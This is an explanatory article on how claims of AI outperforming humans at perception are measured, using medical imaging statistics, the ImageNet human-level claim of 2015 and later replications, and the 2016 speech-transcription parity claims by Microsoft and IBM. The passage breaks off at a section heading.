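# Claims that AI outperforms humans at perception: how they are tested, replicated and reported

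## What it means to say that an AI system outperforms people

Developers and researchers often claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) system does better than people at a perceptual task, such as naming objects in photographs, transcribing telephone calls, matching faces, answering questions about pictures or finding disease in medical scans. Some claim only human parity, meaning that the system's error rate equals that of people on a named test. To support either claim, a team usually runs the system on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and compares the result with a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same task.

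To compare an AI system with people at perception, researchers have to decide what each image or recording really contains, which people to test and which cases to include. Any of these decisions can shift the result by more than the claimed gap between the system and people. A comparison in chess needs little interpretation, because the two sides play each other and one of them wins.

### What a headline leaves out

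The invented headline "AI beats doctors at spotting disease X" cannot be checked because it fits hundreds of different findings. A checkable version would read: "On chest X-rays from emergency patients at three hospitals, version 2.1 of the system found more cases of disease X than twelve general radiologists did, at an equal rate of false alarms. The system's alarm threshold was fixed in advance, and laboratory results determined who had the disease."

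The long version of the claim names the exact system, because developers retrain their products and a result applies only to the version tested. It also limits the task to marking X-rays, which is a smaller job than diagnosing patients, whom a doctor can examine and question. The laboratory results are the reference standard, meaning the answers treated as correct in a test. The mention of emergency patients identifies the target population, meaning the people, images or recordings to which the claim is meant to apply.

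Whether an AI system outperforms doctors also depends on which doctors it is compared with. Takita and colleagues pooled 83 studies of the diagnostic accuracy of AI models. *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries* reports that the models averaged 52.1 percent, within 0.6 points of non-expert physicians and 15.8 points below experts. Newer models have since replaced those tested, but the same AI answers would have supported either "AI matches doctors" or "doctors beat AI", depending on which group a journalist picked.

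For everyday seeing and hearing, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI with the range of human abilities, recommends testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, using the same instructions, response format and tools as the system. This baseline suits a task like recognising a dog, but a system that reads mammograms should be compared with the people who would otherwise read them. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of such claims in tests of language understanding, asks researchers to publish how many people judged each item, what training they had, and whether the human score is an average of individuals or a majority vote. A majority vote cancels out many individual mistakes, so a system can beat the average person but lose to the same people voting together.

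### Thresholds and skill

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Most detection systems give each input a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which a score counts as positive. This threshold, called the operating point, determines both sensitivity and specificity. Lowering it makes the system detect more disease but also raise more false alarms.

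People have operating points too. Suppose that radiologists A and B form equally good impressions of an X-ray, but A acts on a faint suspicion and B waits for a strong one. A might reach a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 70 percent, and B the reverse. Under a standard model, in which suspicion follows one bell curve for healthy patients and another of equal width for sick ones, these results reflect the same ability to tell the two groups apart. Yet if one patient in a hundred is sick, B gives the right answer for about 90 percent of patients and A for about 70 percent, so B would seem the better radiologist to someone who looked only at accuracy.

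To separate skill from the choice of threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. This plot is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUC, is the probability that a system scores a random true case above a random non-case. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A and B are different points on the same curve, which has an AUC of about 0.90.

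Averaging readers' results can make an AI system seem better than the readers when it is only as good as they are. Radiologists A and B lie on the same ROC curve, and their average is 80 percent sensitivity at 80 percent specificity. A system with the same ability, set to 80 percent specificity, would reach about 83 percent sensitivity, because the curve bows outward and the midpoint between two points on it falls below it. Its developers could then report, with correct arithmetic, that it beat the average radiologist by three points.

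Real readers differ in skill as well as in threshold. *Missed diagnoses*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes how David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu separated the two. They studied 4.67 million chest X-rays from the emergency rooms of US veterans' hospitals, where radiologists receive cases at random, and counted a pneumonia as missed if the patient came back within ten days and tested positive. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, whereas they would have missed fewer if radiologists differed only in caution. Skill explained 39 percent of the variation in diagnosis rates and 78 percent of the variation in missed cases. "Better than a radiologist" is therefore a claim about a particular set of radiologists, and a small panel may happen to be strong or weak.

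Instructions can also shift a panel's threshold. *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities* compared an AI system with ten radiologists in India, who were told to "please read for high sensitivity to TB". That instruction suits a screening centre, but the radiologists' specificity partly reflects it. A fair comparison needs sensitivity at matched specificity, or the whole ROC curve. AUC alone is not enough for a clinic, which has to work at one threshold. The US FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance on testing software that marks suspicious areas in medical images, recommends a measure based on the ROC curve together with sensitivity and specificity. It says that sensitivity and specificity should be based on readers' explicit decisions, such as whether to recall a patient.

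### How rarity changes the meaning of an alarm

A clinic that has to follow up the alarms needs to know what share of them are right. That share depends on the system's sensitivity and specificity, and also on prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease. The table applies one system, with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, to two groups of 10,000 people.

| | 1 percent have the disease | 50 percent have the disease |
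|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 5,000 |
| True alarms | 90 | 4,500 |
| People without the disease | 9,900 | 5,000 |
| False alarms | 990 | 500 |
| Share of alarms that are right | about 8 percent | 90 percent |

The software is the same in both columns. In the first, there are so many healthy people that a tenth of them far outnumber nearly all of the sick.

The same effect occurs in hospitals. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, estimates that around 40 to 50 percent of AI alerts for bleeding in the brain are false among unselected emergency department patients. The software can still be useful there, since fewer than 2 percent of the scans it clears contain a bleed, and a radiologist can look first at the ones it flags. But if the share of correct alerts were measured on a test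 set in which half the scans showed bleeds, a department buying the software would expect far fewer false alerts than it would get.

Researchers have good reason to fill test sets with disease cases, because a study of ordinary patients may need an enormous number of them to yield enough cases of a rare condition. The FDA therefore accepts these enriched sets in a reader study, a test in which people interpret the same images as the system under set conditions. It also warns that readers who sense that disease is unusually common may change how they read, and that they know no patient's treatment depends on their answer. Both effects can make people's scores in a laboratory a poor guide to how well they read images in a clinic.

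Enrichment also tends to change how common, severe and varied the cases are (the case mix). A set full of large, obvious tumours raises sensitivity for both people and software, while a set of difficult ones may widen or reverse the gap between them, depending on which cases each tends to miss. The table keeps sensitivity the same across prevalences, which assumes that the sick people in both groups are equally easy to detect.

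### Chance, pairing and margins

If a system finds 90 of 100 cancers, its measured sensitivity is 90 percent, but a different 100 cancers would have given a somewhat different figure. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true values compatible with the result, runs from 82 to 95 percent. If the system finds 900 of 1,000 cancers, the interval narrows to 88 to 92 percent. Sensitivity is calculated only from people who have cancer, so testing the 10,000 people in the table's first column, of whom 100 have cancer, measures it no more precisely than testing those 100 alone. The choice of readers also adds uncertainty, so an interval that accounts only for the choice of patients will be too narrow for any claim about radiologists in general.

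When a system and a person judge the same cases, the standard way to compare them is McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where they disagree. Suppose the system finds 90 of 100 cancers and a radiologist finds 84. The system may have found everything the radiologist found and six more. If the two were equally good, a difference at least that lopsided would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. Or the system may have found 16 cancers that the radiologist missed, and missed 10 that the radiologist found. The totals are the same, but chance would now produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

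Published comparisons often don't establish which people an AI system outperforms, or at what task. *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis* pooled eight studies in which AI and clinicians worked from the same patient datasets. The AI systems reached 88 percent on both sensitivity and specificity, compared with 77 and 80 percent for the clinicians. The gap is large and may well be real, but the studies had no formal paired tests and mixed types of scan and levels of clinical experience. The pooled figures therefore don't show which clinicians the AI would outperform, or on which scans.

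Many medical studies test a weaker claim than superiority, called non-inferiority, which is that one method is not worse than another by more than a margin set in advance. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* compared software with clinicians on the same heart tracings and set the margin at five percentage points. The software would count as non-inferior if the whole confidence interval for its difference from the clinicians lay above minus five. An interval from minus four to plus two would meet this test, but one from minus nine to plus seven would not, even though both show "no significant difference", because the wider interval leaves open that the software is much worse.

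Researchers often mistake a failure to find a difference for evidence of equivalence. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated or concluded equivalence between treatments. In 59 of them, researchers claimed equivalence only because a test had found no significant difference. The 0.6-point difference between AI models and non-expert physicians could be misread in the same way. Without a confidence interval and an equivalence margin, it does not establish that the two are equivalent.

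Superiority requires the whole interval to lie above zero, and researchers commonly test for it once they have shown non-inferiority. Even then, the gain may be tiny. In *Non-inferiority versus superiority drug claims*, Ganju and Rom (2017) point out that if a new treatment is better by less than the margin, its makers can by convention claim superiority, even though the old treatment is "not inferior" to the new one by the trial's own standard. Similarly, an AI system that beats radiologists by a statistically significant one point in a study with a five-point margin is better by an amount that the study's designers had agreed in advance to disregard.

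### New data and new populations

Developers normally hold back some of their data for testing. This internal validation shows whether the system learned more than the particular examples it trained on, but not whether it depends on something peculiar to the source of the data, such as one hospital's scanners or its way of selecting patients. Researchers need external validation to check for such dependence. They test the finished system on data from sites or populations that were not used to build it.

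Held-out data also becomes a less reliable test when it is reused. If a team repeatedly tests and adjusts a system on the same cases, it gradually fits the system to them, even if no case ever enters the training set. The FDA discourages such reuse and, where a company insists on it, asks for a log of every access and a barrier between the test cases and the developers. Overlap between training and test data is a worse problem, and it also inflates scores.

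The studies with the most impressive results often use the least demanding tests. *Artificial intelligence for early diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment*, a review of 71 studies, found that some of the most striking results came from single centres, internal validation or highly selected patients. Only eight of the 71 studies directly compared AI with physicians.

Replication means repeating a test, with new data or a new team, to see whether the result holds. In practice researchers use the word for three quite different checks:

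- **Same data, new team.** Independent researchers rerun the original code on the original data. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report commissioned to settle such terms across the sciences, calls this reproducibility. A failure points to an error or to an undisclosed choice in the analysis.
- **New data, same source.** Researchers collect fresh cases from the same hospitals or the same stock of photographs and ask the same question again. A result that now disappears probably owed something to luck or to tuning on the old cases.
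- **New population.** Researchers take the system to other hospitals, countries, accents or cameras. The National Academies use the word generalizability for how far a result applies in such settings. If performance drops, the original figure may still be correct for the people it came from, and the mistake lies in having claimed it for everyone.

The term "replicability" has no settled meaning. *Reproducibility of deep learning in digital pathology whole slide image analysis* explains that the Association for Computing Machinery reserves it for cases where a different team gets the same result with materials it developed independently. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's announcement that a result "replicated" until they know what changed between the two tests. Replication is also seldom a plain pass or fail. If sensitivity falls from 90 to 86 percent in a new country, the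 result has partly replicated, and whether 86 percent still beats people depends on how well people do on the same new cases.

### When people supply the right answers

For many perceptual tasks, the only available reference standard is human judgement. Several people label each image or clip, and researchers combine their labels and treat the result as the correct answer. This limits how well a system more accurate than the labellers can score. Suppose the combined labels are right for 95 of 100 yes-or-no items. A perfect system would score 95, because its correct answers on the other five would count as errors. A system that copied the labels, mistakes included, would score 100 despite being right on only 95 items.

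A system that was as accurate as the labellers, but made mistakes unrelated to theirs, would score lower than either, at about 90 or 91. Errors in a reference standard can therefore raise or lower a system's score, depending on whether it tends to make the same errors. People who share the labellers' training and habits will often share their mistakes too, which raises the human baseline and can hide a machine's real advantage. Conversely, a system trained on labels from the same people may learn their habits and outscore an outside expert who sees more accurately than any of them.

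Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* uses chess to illustrate the problem. In 1970, grandmasters could have graded a program's moves. Their grades would have tracked its strength for decades but begun to fail by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won. Chess programs can instead be tested by playing one another, but medical imaging has no such contest. If radiologists supply the answers, software that detects a cancer no radiologist can yet see gets a lower score.

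Errors in a test's labels matter more as a system's score approaches the accuracy of the labels. *TamilEOT* (2026), which tests whether software can tell when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, estimates that its labels are right 97.1 percent of the time. A system that scored much higher would be agreeing with the labellers' mistakes. The best model scored 86.13 percent, so label errors were not yet what limited it. The estimate rests on one listener's judgements of 197 clips, and a second hearing showed that three of those judgements were wrong.

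*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) partly solves the problem of measuring accuracy near the ceiling by showing how to bound the accuracy of people and machines without knowing the right answers. If two people are each right with probability *p*, and one tends to be right when the other is, then both are right, and so agree, at least *p*² of the time. Agreement on 81 percent of items therefore means that *p* is at most 90 percent. The machine's agreement with the majority label is a lower bound on its true accuracy, provided that on items where the majority is wrong, the machine gives the right answer more often than it repeats the mistake. When the machine's lower bound exceeds the human upper bound, the machine is more accurate than the average labeller.

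Xu and colleagues first tested the method on 100 generated images with known answers, asking ten online workers to pick the most common colour or shape in each. The bounds held. The researchers then applied the method to existing language benchmarks. On 10,000 items about whether one sentence follows from another, the average labeller could be at most 90.4 percent accurate, while the best model agreed with the combined labels on 91.9 percent. This gave over 99.9 percent confidence that the model was more accurate. On 1,821 film-review items, another model also scored above the human bound, but confidence was at most 62 percent because the sample was smaller. The method's weak point is the condition about mistakes. A model trained on labels from similar people may well have learned to repeat their shared errors, in which case its agreement with them is no longer a lower bound on its accuracy.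 Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumptions against a small set of items with known answers.

The method also assumes that a right answer exists. When people label the emotion in a text, they may disagree because the text is ambiguous, which limits how well any system can predict their labels. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates that limit from one half of the labellers and scores the system against the other half. It treats a score above the limit as a reason to suspect a fault, such as leaked test labels or a limit set too low, rather than to announce superhuman performance.

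When an independent outcome, such as a biopsy or a cancer found in later follow-up, decides the answer, a system can get credit for being right where every radiologist was wrong. But the outcome has to be available for the people the radiologists cleared as well as for those they flagged. If only the patients they flagged have biopsies, a tumour that the software alone detected is either left out of the record or counted as a false alarm. Follow-up has to last long enough for missed disease to appear, though long follow-up also picks up disease that began after the scan, which counts against both radiologists and software. A biopsy needle can also miss the tumour, so this standard has errors too, but they don't come from people looking at the same images.

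## Object recognition: the ImageNet claim of 2015

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs from the web that researchers sorted under some 22,000 nouns with the help of paid online workers. From 2010, the researchers ran a yearly contest using part of the collection. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.2 million labelled images from 1,000 categories, including "cowboy boot", "killer whale" and 118 breeds of dog. The systems then had to name the object in 100,000 other images whose labels the organisers kept secret.

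Each image has one official label, although many show several things. A photograph labelled "desk" may also contain a screen, a keyboard and a coffee mug, which are all categories too, and a system cannot tell from the picture which one is the official label. The organisers therefore adopted top-5 scoring, under which a system lists five categories and is scored as correct if the label is among them. The stricter top-1 score allows only one guess. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winner's top-5 error fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 6.7 percent in 2014.

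### One annotator's 5.1 percent

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of people on the same task. The researchers built a web page that showed a test image beside all 1,000 category names, each with 13 example photographs, and asked the annotator to click on five categories. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they didn't know that a fitting category existed, so the researchers relied on two annotators who practised first. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images and got 5.1 percent of them wrong. The other practised on 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0 percent wrong.

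GoogLeNet, the winning system of 2014, had an error rate of 6.8 percent on the first annotator's images, so the better-trained person was ahead at that point. This annotator's error rate of 5.1 percent became known as human-level performance, while the second annotator's 12.0 percent is rarely mentioned.

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers: Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification* (He, Zhang et al., 2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.94 percent. Microsoft, the researchers' employer, announced the result as a milestone in *Microsoft Researchers' Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone* (Eckel, 2015).

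The margin was 0.16 percentage points. With 1,500 images, the 95 percent confidence interval for the annotator's error runs from about 4.1 to 6.3 percent, so the comparison can't establish which of the two was better even on this test. The researchers also got the 4.94 percent by combining the outputs of six networks. Their best single network had an error of 5.71 percent on the public validation images, which is worse than the annotator's figure. The annotator worked alone, but Russakovsky and colleagues also checked what a second person might add. On 204 images that two annotators had both labelled, both were wrong on 2.4 percent, while GoogLeNet was wrong on 4.9 percent. That calculation favours people, since it allows them ten guesses per image and counts a correct answer from either annotator.

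Most of the annotator's mistakes also came from not knowing the categories well enough, rather than from poor eyesight. Of roughly 76 errors, Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 28 to confusion between similar species or breeds and another 18 to categories that the annotator had not thought of. Someone who knew the species and breeds and had memorised the list of categories might therefore have got only about 2 percent of the images wrong. The networks had trained on more than a thousand pictures per category, whereas the annotator had 13 on the screen and could rule out "Kelpie" for a brown dog because every Kelpie in the examples was black. GoogLeNet confused similar species or breeds only 7 times. Small or thin objects caused 22 of its errors but none of the annotator's. Another 13 of its errors involved photographs altered by colour filters, and 6 involved sketches, statues and plush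 toys.

He and colleagues claimed less in the text of their paper than in its subtitle. They noted that the annotator had trouble with fine distinctions, and wrote that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, since machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects. Their own system missed 49 percent of letter openers. Later winners did beat the annotator's 5.1 percent error rate by more than chance would explain, with 3.57 percent in 2015 and 2.25 percent in 2017, after which the organisers retired the contest. But the comparison was still with the same annotator, whose score the 2026 textbook gives as what "a trained human" achieves.

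### A new test set from the same source

By 2019 researchers had been comparing systems on the same images for almost a decade and might have unintentionally tuned them to those images. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set, following the original process as closely as possible. They drew candidates from the photo site Flickr, using the same kind of search queries and photographs uploaded in a similar period. Online workers then saw grids of photographs with a category name and selected those that matched it. The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how clearly the image shows the labelled category. For each category the researchers sampled ten new images with selection frequencies matching those of the old ones, for a total of 10,000.

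Every model did worse on the new images, with top-1 accuracy typically 11 to 14 points lower. The best model's top-1 accuracy fell from 83 to 72 percent, and its top-5 accuracy fell from 96 to 90 percent, roughly the level of the contest winners five years earlier.

Chance couldn't explain the drop, because with 10,000 images it moves a score by only about one point. Tuning to the old images didn't fit the results either. It should have inflated the newest models' scores most, yet the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old set went with 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder and that even this small change lowered the models' accuracy substantially. When they kept only the easiest candidate photographs, the scores returned almost exactly to their original level.

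Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argued that the matching itself had made the new set harder. Recht and colleagues had estimated each image's selection frequency from only about ten workers, so the estimates were subject to chance. The Flickr candidates included many poor images, while the old test images had already been filtered. A candidate selected by eight workers in ten was therefore more likely to have been overrated by chance than an old image with the same score. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to tossing many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins have the same record as two-headed coins, but would probably land tails on some later tosses.

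Engstrom and colleagues repeated the measurement, showing every new image and a sample of the old ones to 40 workers each. The average selection frequency was 85.2 percent for the old images and 80.7 percent for the new, whereas the first measurement had put the new ones slightly ahead. After correcting for the bias, they could not explain 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy. The drop was real, but most of it came from a flaw in the matching, so it is weak evidence that models fail on any new photograph.

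### Five people on both test sets

If the new images are harder, people should also do worse on them. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, tested this with five trained labellers, all co-authors of the paper. To replace the existing scoring, three of the five first marked as right or wrong every answer that 72 models had given on about 40,000 old and new images, so an image could have several correct labels. Under this multi-label scoring, a model or person gives one answer per image, which counts as correct if it matches any of that image's correct labels.

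All five then practised on 3,000 other images. They wrote a guide to the fine distinctions, consulted a dog-show judge, and had 100 example photographs per category, compared with 13 for the 2014 annotators. For the test, each labelled 1,000 old and 1,000 new images in shuffled order, which typically took 36 hours. The table gives the percentage correct, with separate columns for the 590 categories of inanimate objects.

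| | Old images | New images | Old, objects only | New, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a standard network | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| Best model of 2020 | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Labeller A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Labeller B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
| Labeller C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Labeller D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Labeller E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

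On the old images, the best model was about level with the people. Labeller E did better by a margin that chance would produce about 4 percent of the time, which is weak evidence because E was the best of five. On the new images, all five people scored higher than the model. Their scores fell by no more than a point between the old images and the new, while the models' scores fell by five to eight points. All five people also scored 3 to 9 points above the level that systems had reached in early 2015, so that year's claim does not hold when the comparison is with people who had prepared properly.

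The results for objects, such as cups and nails, exclude the dog breeds. On the old photographs of objects, every labeller reached at least 97 percent accuracy, and the best model reached 95 percent. On the new ones, the best labeller outscored the best model by more than ten points.

These scores can be consistent with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that the new images are harder, although the two seem to conflict. A photograph of an unusual throne may make a hurried online worker hesitate, but not someone who has studied the category list for two months. If so, the new images are harder for models and casual workers but hardly any harder for trained people.

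The study has weaknesses of its own. Three of the labellers had already reviewed the test images, though they then avoided them for six months, and labellers D and E, who had never seen the images, did no worse. A more serious problem is that the same five people later decided which of their answers were correct. They couldn't see which answers were their own, but a mistake they all shared would have counted as right, and shared mistakes are more likely when identifying terriers than cups. The labellers were also unusually motivated, and an ordinary adult with no training would score far lower than any of them.

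### What wrong labels hide

The review showed that the official labels are a poor guide to accuracy. Shankar and colleagues found that 18.2 percent of the old images had more than one correct label. Compared with multi-label scoring, top-1 scoring understated the typical model's accuracy by 8.9 percentage points because it marked some correct answers wrong. Top-5 scoring overstated it by 7.4 points. For example, the contest has exactly five categories of turtle, so a system that recognises a turtle can list all five and be marked correct even if it cannot tell which kind it is.

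Other checks of the labels found similar faults. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that in nearly a third of images with several objects, the official label is not the one that people most often pick as the main object. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) had five people judge each plausible label for the 50,000 validation images, and was left with no acceptable label for 3,163 of them.

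Such errors can also make AI look worse than it is. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) tested general chat models that accept images, such as GPT-4o, on ImageNet images with corrected labels. Their accuracy rose by up to 10.8 points, and the gap between them and networks trained on ImageNet shrank by almost half. Those networks had learned the quirks of ImageNet's original labels, whereas the chat models were often marked wrong for correct answers. In about half of the disputed cases with a single label, the annotators replaced that label with GPT-4o's answer or added the answer alongside it.

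*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) has since relabelled the whole validation set and warns that faulty labels can change which model ranks first. Its annotators worked with suggestions from AI models, which makes such a large job manageable. But annotators may accept plausible suggestions too easily, and the corrected labels would then favour models that make the same suggestions.

### The headline of 2024

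In 2024 *Nature* ran the headline "AI now beats humans at basic tasks" over an article that included image classification among those tasks. The article drew on Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), an annual survey that plots the best AI score on each of nine benchmarks as a percentage of a human baseline. For image classification, the report uses the ImageNet top-5 score, on which AI passed the human baseline in 2015. Shankar and colleagues point out that the widely publicised human figure for that score comes from the annotator who labelled 1,500 images. The headline's claim about image classification therefore most likely rests on a comparison with one person in 2014, who had difficulty identifying dog breeds.

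The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell answered in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* Her main point is that a system can beat people on a benchmark without beating them at the ability the benchmark is named after. Benchmark makers name their tests after general abilities, such as "image classification" or "reading comprehension", in the hope that the tests measure them. She gives four reasons why a score may mislead. The test items may have leaked into the training data, or the system may have trained on very similar items. The system may rely on shortcuts, as when a skin-cancer classifier treated the ruler in a photograph as a sign of malignancy. The score also may not predict performance outside the test in the way a person's would.

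Shortcuts are a more likely explanation of the 2015 result than leaked answers, because the organisers kept the test labels secret and He and colleagues trained only on the images provided. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best entry for each category and found that systems correctly named very large things, such as mosques and boathouses, 96 percent of the time, but both named and located them only 73 percent of the time. They suspected that the systems were using distinctive backgrounds to identify the objects. *An obstacle course to make AI better* (Axios, 2019) reported that leading systems performed 40 to 45 percent worse on ObjectNet, a test that researchers at MIT and IBM built to remove such clues.

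### Newer models, different mistakes

Mitchell's objection is logically sound, but the evidence behind it is dated. Models trained on much larger image collections have since closed much of the gap on unfamiliar and distorted pictures. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that the best of them matched or beat people on most of its tests with noisy, blurred or otherwise altered images, although the people saw each image only briefly. *LAION-C* (2025) introduced new kinds of distortion, because the usual ones already appear in the web data used to train models, and the best models matched or beat the best human observers. For images that people recognise only after a longer look, Simon Kornblith, a researcher at Anthropic, judged in MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* (2023) that the best systems were "only a bit worse than humans".

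Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* still lists ImageNet among the benchmarks on which AI meets or exceeds the human level. That is surely right for untrained people, if only because few of them can name 118 breeds of dog, but it is less settled for trained people. The labellers beat the models of 2020 on plain objects, though the results on distorted images suggest that this lead has since shrunk or gone.

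Even where scores are equal, people and models tend to fail on different images. The usual measure of this is error consistency, which compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Error consistency between two observers is 0 if their errors coincide only by chance and 1 if they fail on exactly the same images. In *LAION-C*, models and people had values between 0.15 and 0.45. At those values, two observers who each get 10 images in 100 wrong would share between two and five errors, compared with one by chance.

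People differ from one another too, so a low consistency value alone doesn't show that machines see in a fundamentally different way from humans. The counts from the 2014 test give a consistency of about 0.30 between the first annotator and GoogLeNet, and about 0.23 between the two annotators, though the second figure is based on only 204 images. Comparisons therefore also need a human-to-human value. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) provides one for each type of distortion. Under mild distortion, people agreed with each other about equally across types, but under severe distortion their agreement varied by type and fell most when the researchers filtered out either the coarse or the fine detail. How human a model's errors look thus depends on the distortion and on how much people agree with each other.

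Combining human and AI judgments can improve accuracy because the two make different mistakes. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, found that models with higher overall accuracy than people still made consistently different mistakes, and that a simple method of combining the two did better than people alone, AI alone or two AI systems together. The 2014 results had already shown that a similar gain was possible, since the annotator got about 76 of the 1,500 images wrong and GoogLeNet about 102, but both failed on only 30.

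## Speech transcription: the human parity claim of 2016

The ImageNet claim of 2015 was based on comparing software with one annotator. A year later, researchers at Microsoft claimed human parity in transcribing telephone conversations. Their claim was harder to dismiss because they had compared their system with professional transcribers. Researchers at IBM then hired other professional transcribers, who did better.

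### Word error rate

The usual score for a transcript is its word error rate (WER). A program lines the transcript up with a reference transcript and finds the smallest number of word changes that would turn one into the other:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substitutions (wrong words), D the number of deletions (missing words), I the number of insertions (extra words) and N the number of words in the reference. Suppose someone says "I think she was going to the market" and the transcript reads "think she is going to the the market". The transcript has one deletion ("I"), one substitution ("is" for "was") and one insertion (the second "the"). Three errors against eight reference words give a WER of 37.5 percent.

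Insertions can push the word error rate (WER) above 100 percent. In *Too Good to Be True*, a comparison of human listeners and software, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) report that OpenAI's speech model Whisper sometimes repeated itself so often that its WER on a recording exceeded 2,000 percent.

WER gives every word the same weight, so missing "uh" counts as much as missing "not". A wrong guess and an omission each count as one error, which favours a system that always guesses over a person who leaves out words they can't make out. Researchers also have to decide before scoring whether "gonna" matches "going to" and whether to ignore punctuation. When de Oliveira and colleagues left punctuation in, models that don't produce it lost about 10 points of accuracy.

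### Two sets of professionals

Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, used a standard test set from 2000 with two parts of roughly 21,000 words each. Pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic in the Switchboard part, while friends and relatives talk about whatever they like in the CallHome part.

To measure human performance, the Microsoft researchers added the test recordings, without comment, to the audio a commercial vendor transcribed for the company each week. One person transcribed each recording from scratch, and a second listened to it and corrected errors. The transcribers and the system were both given short segments from one side of the call. The transcribers' word error rate was 5.9 percent on Switchboard and 11.3 percent on CallHome, compared with 5.8 and 11.0 percent for the system.

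The gap on Switchboard is about 21 words. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), by Stolcke and Droppo, two of the Microsoft researchers, found no statistically significant difference between the system and the transcribers. It also reports that the system's individual components had word error rates of 6.4 to 7.7 percent on Switchboard, so, as with ImageNet in 2015, only a combination of networks got below the human error rate.

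IBM's researchers thought 5.9 percent was high because the usually cited figure was 4 percent, although nobody could trace that figure further than a "personal communication". *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) describes a more careful measurement. IBM's vendor picked transcribers with good records and taught them the conventions behind the reference transcripts. Three people independently transcribed all the recordings, taking 12 to 14 hours for each hour of audio, and a senior colleague checked their work.

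| WER, percent | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| IBM's transcriber 1, before and after checking | 6.1, 5.6 | 8.7, 7.8 |
| IBM's transcriber 2, before and after checking | 5.3, 5.1 | 6.9, 6.8 |
| IBM's transcriber 3, before and after checking | 5.7, 5.2 | 8.0, 7.6 |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| IBM's system | 5.5 | 10.3 |

Saon and colleagues took the best transcriber's checked work as the human level, with error rates of 5.1 percent on Switchboard and 6.8 percent on CallHome. They concluded that their own system had not reached parity, although it made fewer errors than Microsoft's. Choosing the best of three people after seeing their scores somewhat overstates human accuracy. This choice affects the result on Switchboard, where IBM's system beat transcriber 1 and lost to the other two. On CallHome all three transcribers beat both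 systems, even before their work was checked. Microsoft's claim of parity on CallHome holds only for the routine transcription it had paid for.

Most of the difference between the two human scores on CallHome came from missing words. Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, compared with 20 and 18 times for IBM's best transcriber. Stolcke and Droppo suggest that having the entire conversation helped IBM's transcribers, because they could get used to a speaker's vocabulary and style. Microsoft gave people and software the same audio, which is fair, but someone transcribing a call would normally hear all of it.

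Stolcke and Droppo accept that IBM's effort came closer to the limits of human accuracy, but ask where to stop, since a larger group of transcribers who could confer would do better still. Microsoft's later journal version is more cautiously titled *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, and says that, with enough matched training data, systems "are approximating human parity". Systems later passed IBM's human figure for Switchboard, and *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) puts the best result by then at a word error rate of 4.3 percent.

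### Familiar voices and different mistakes

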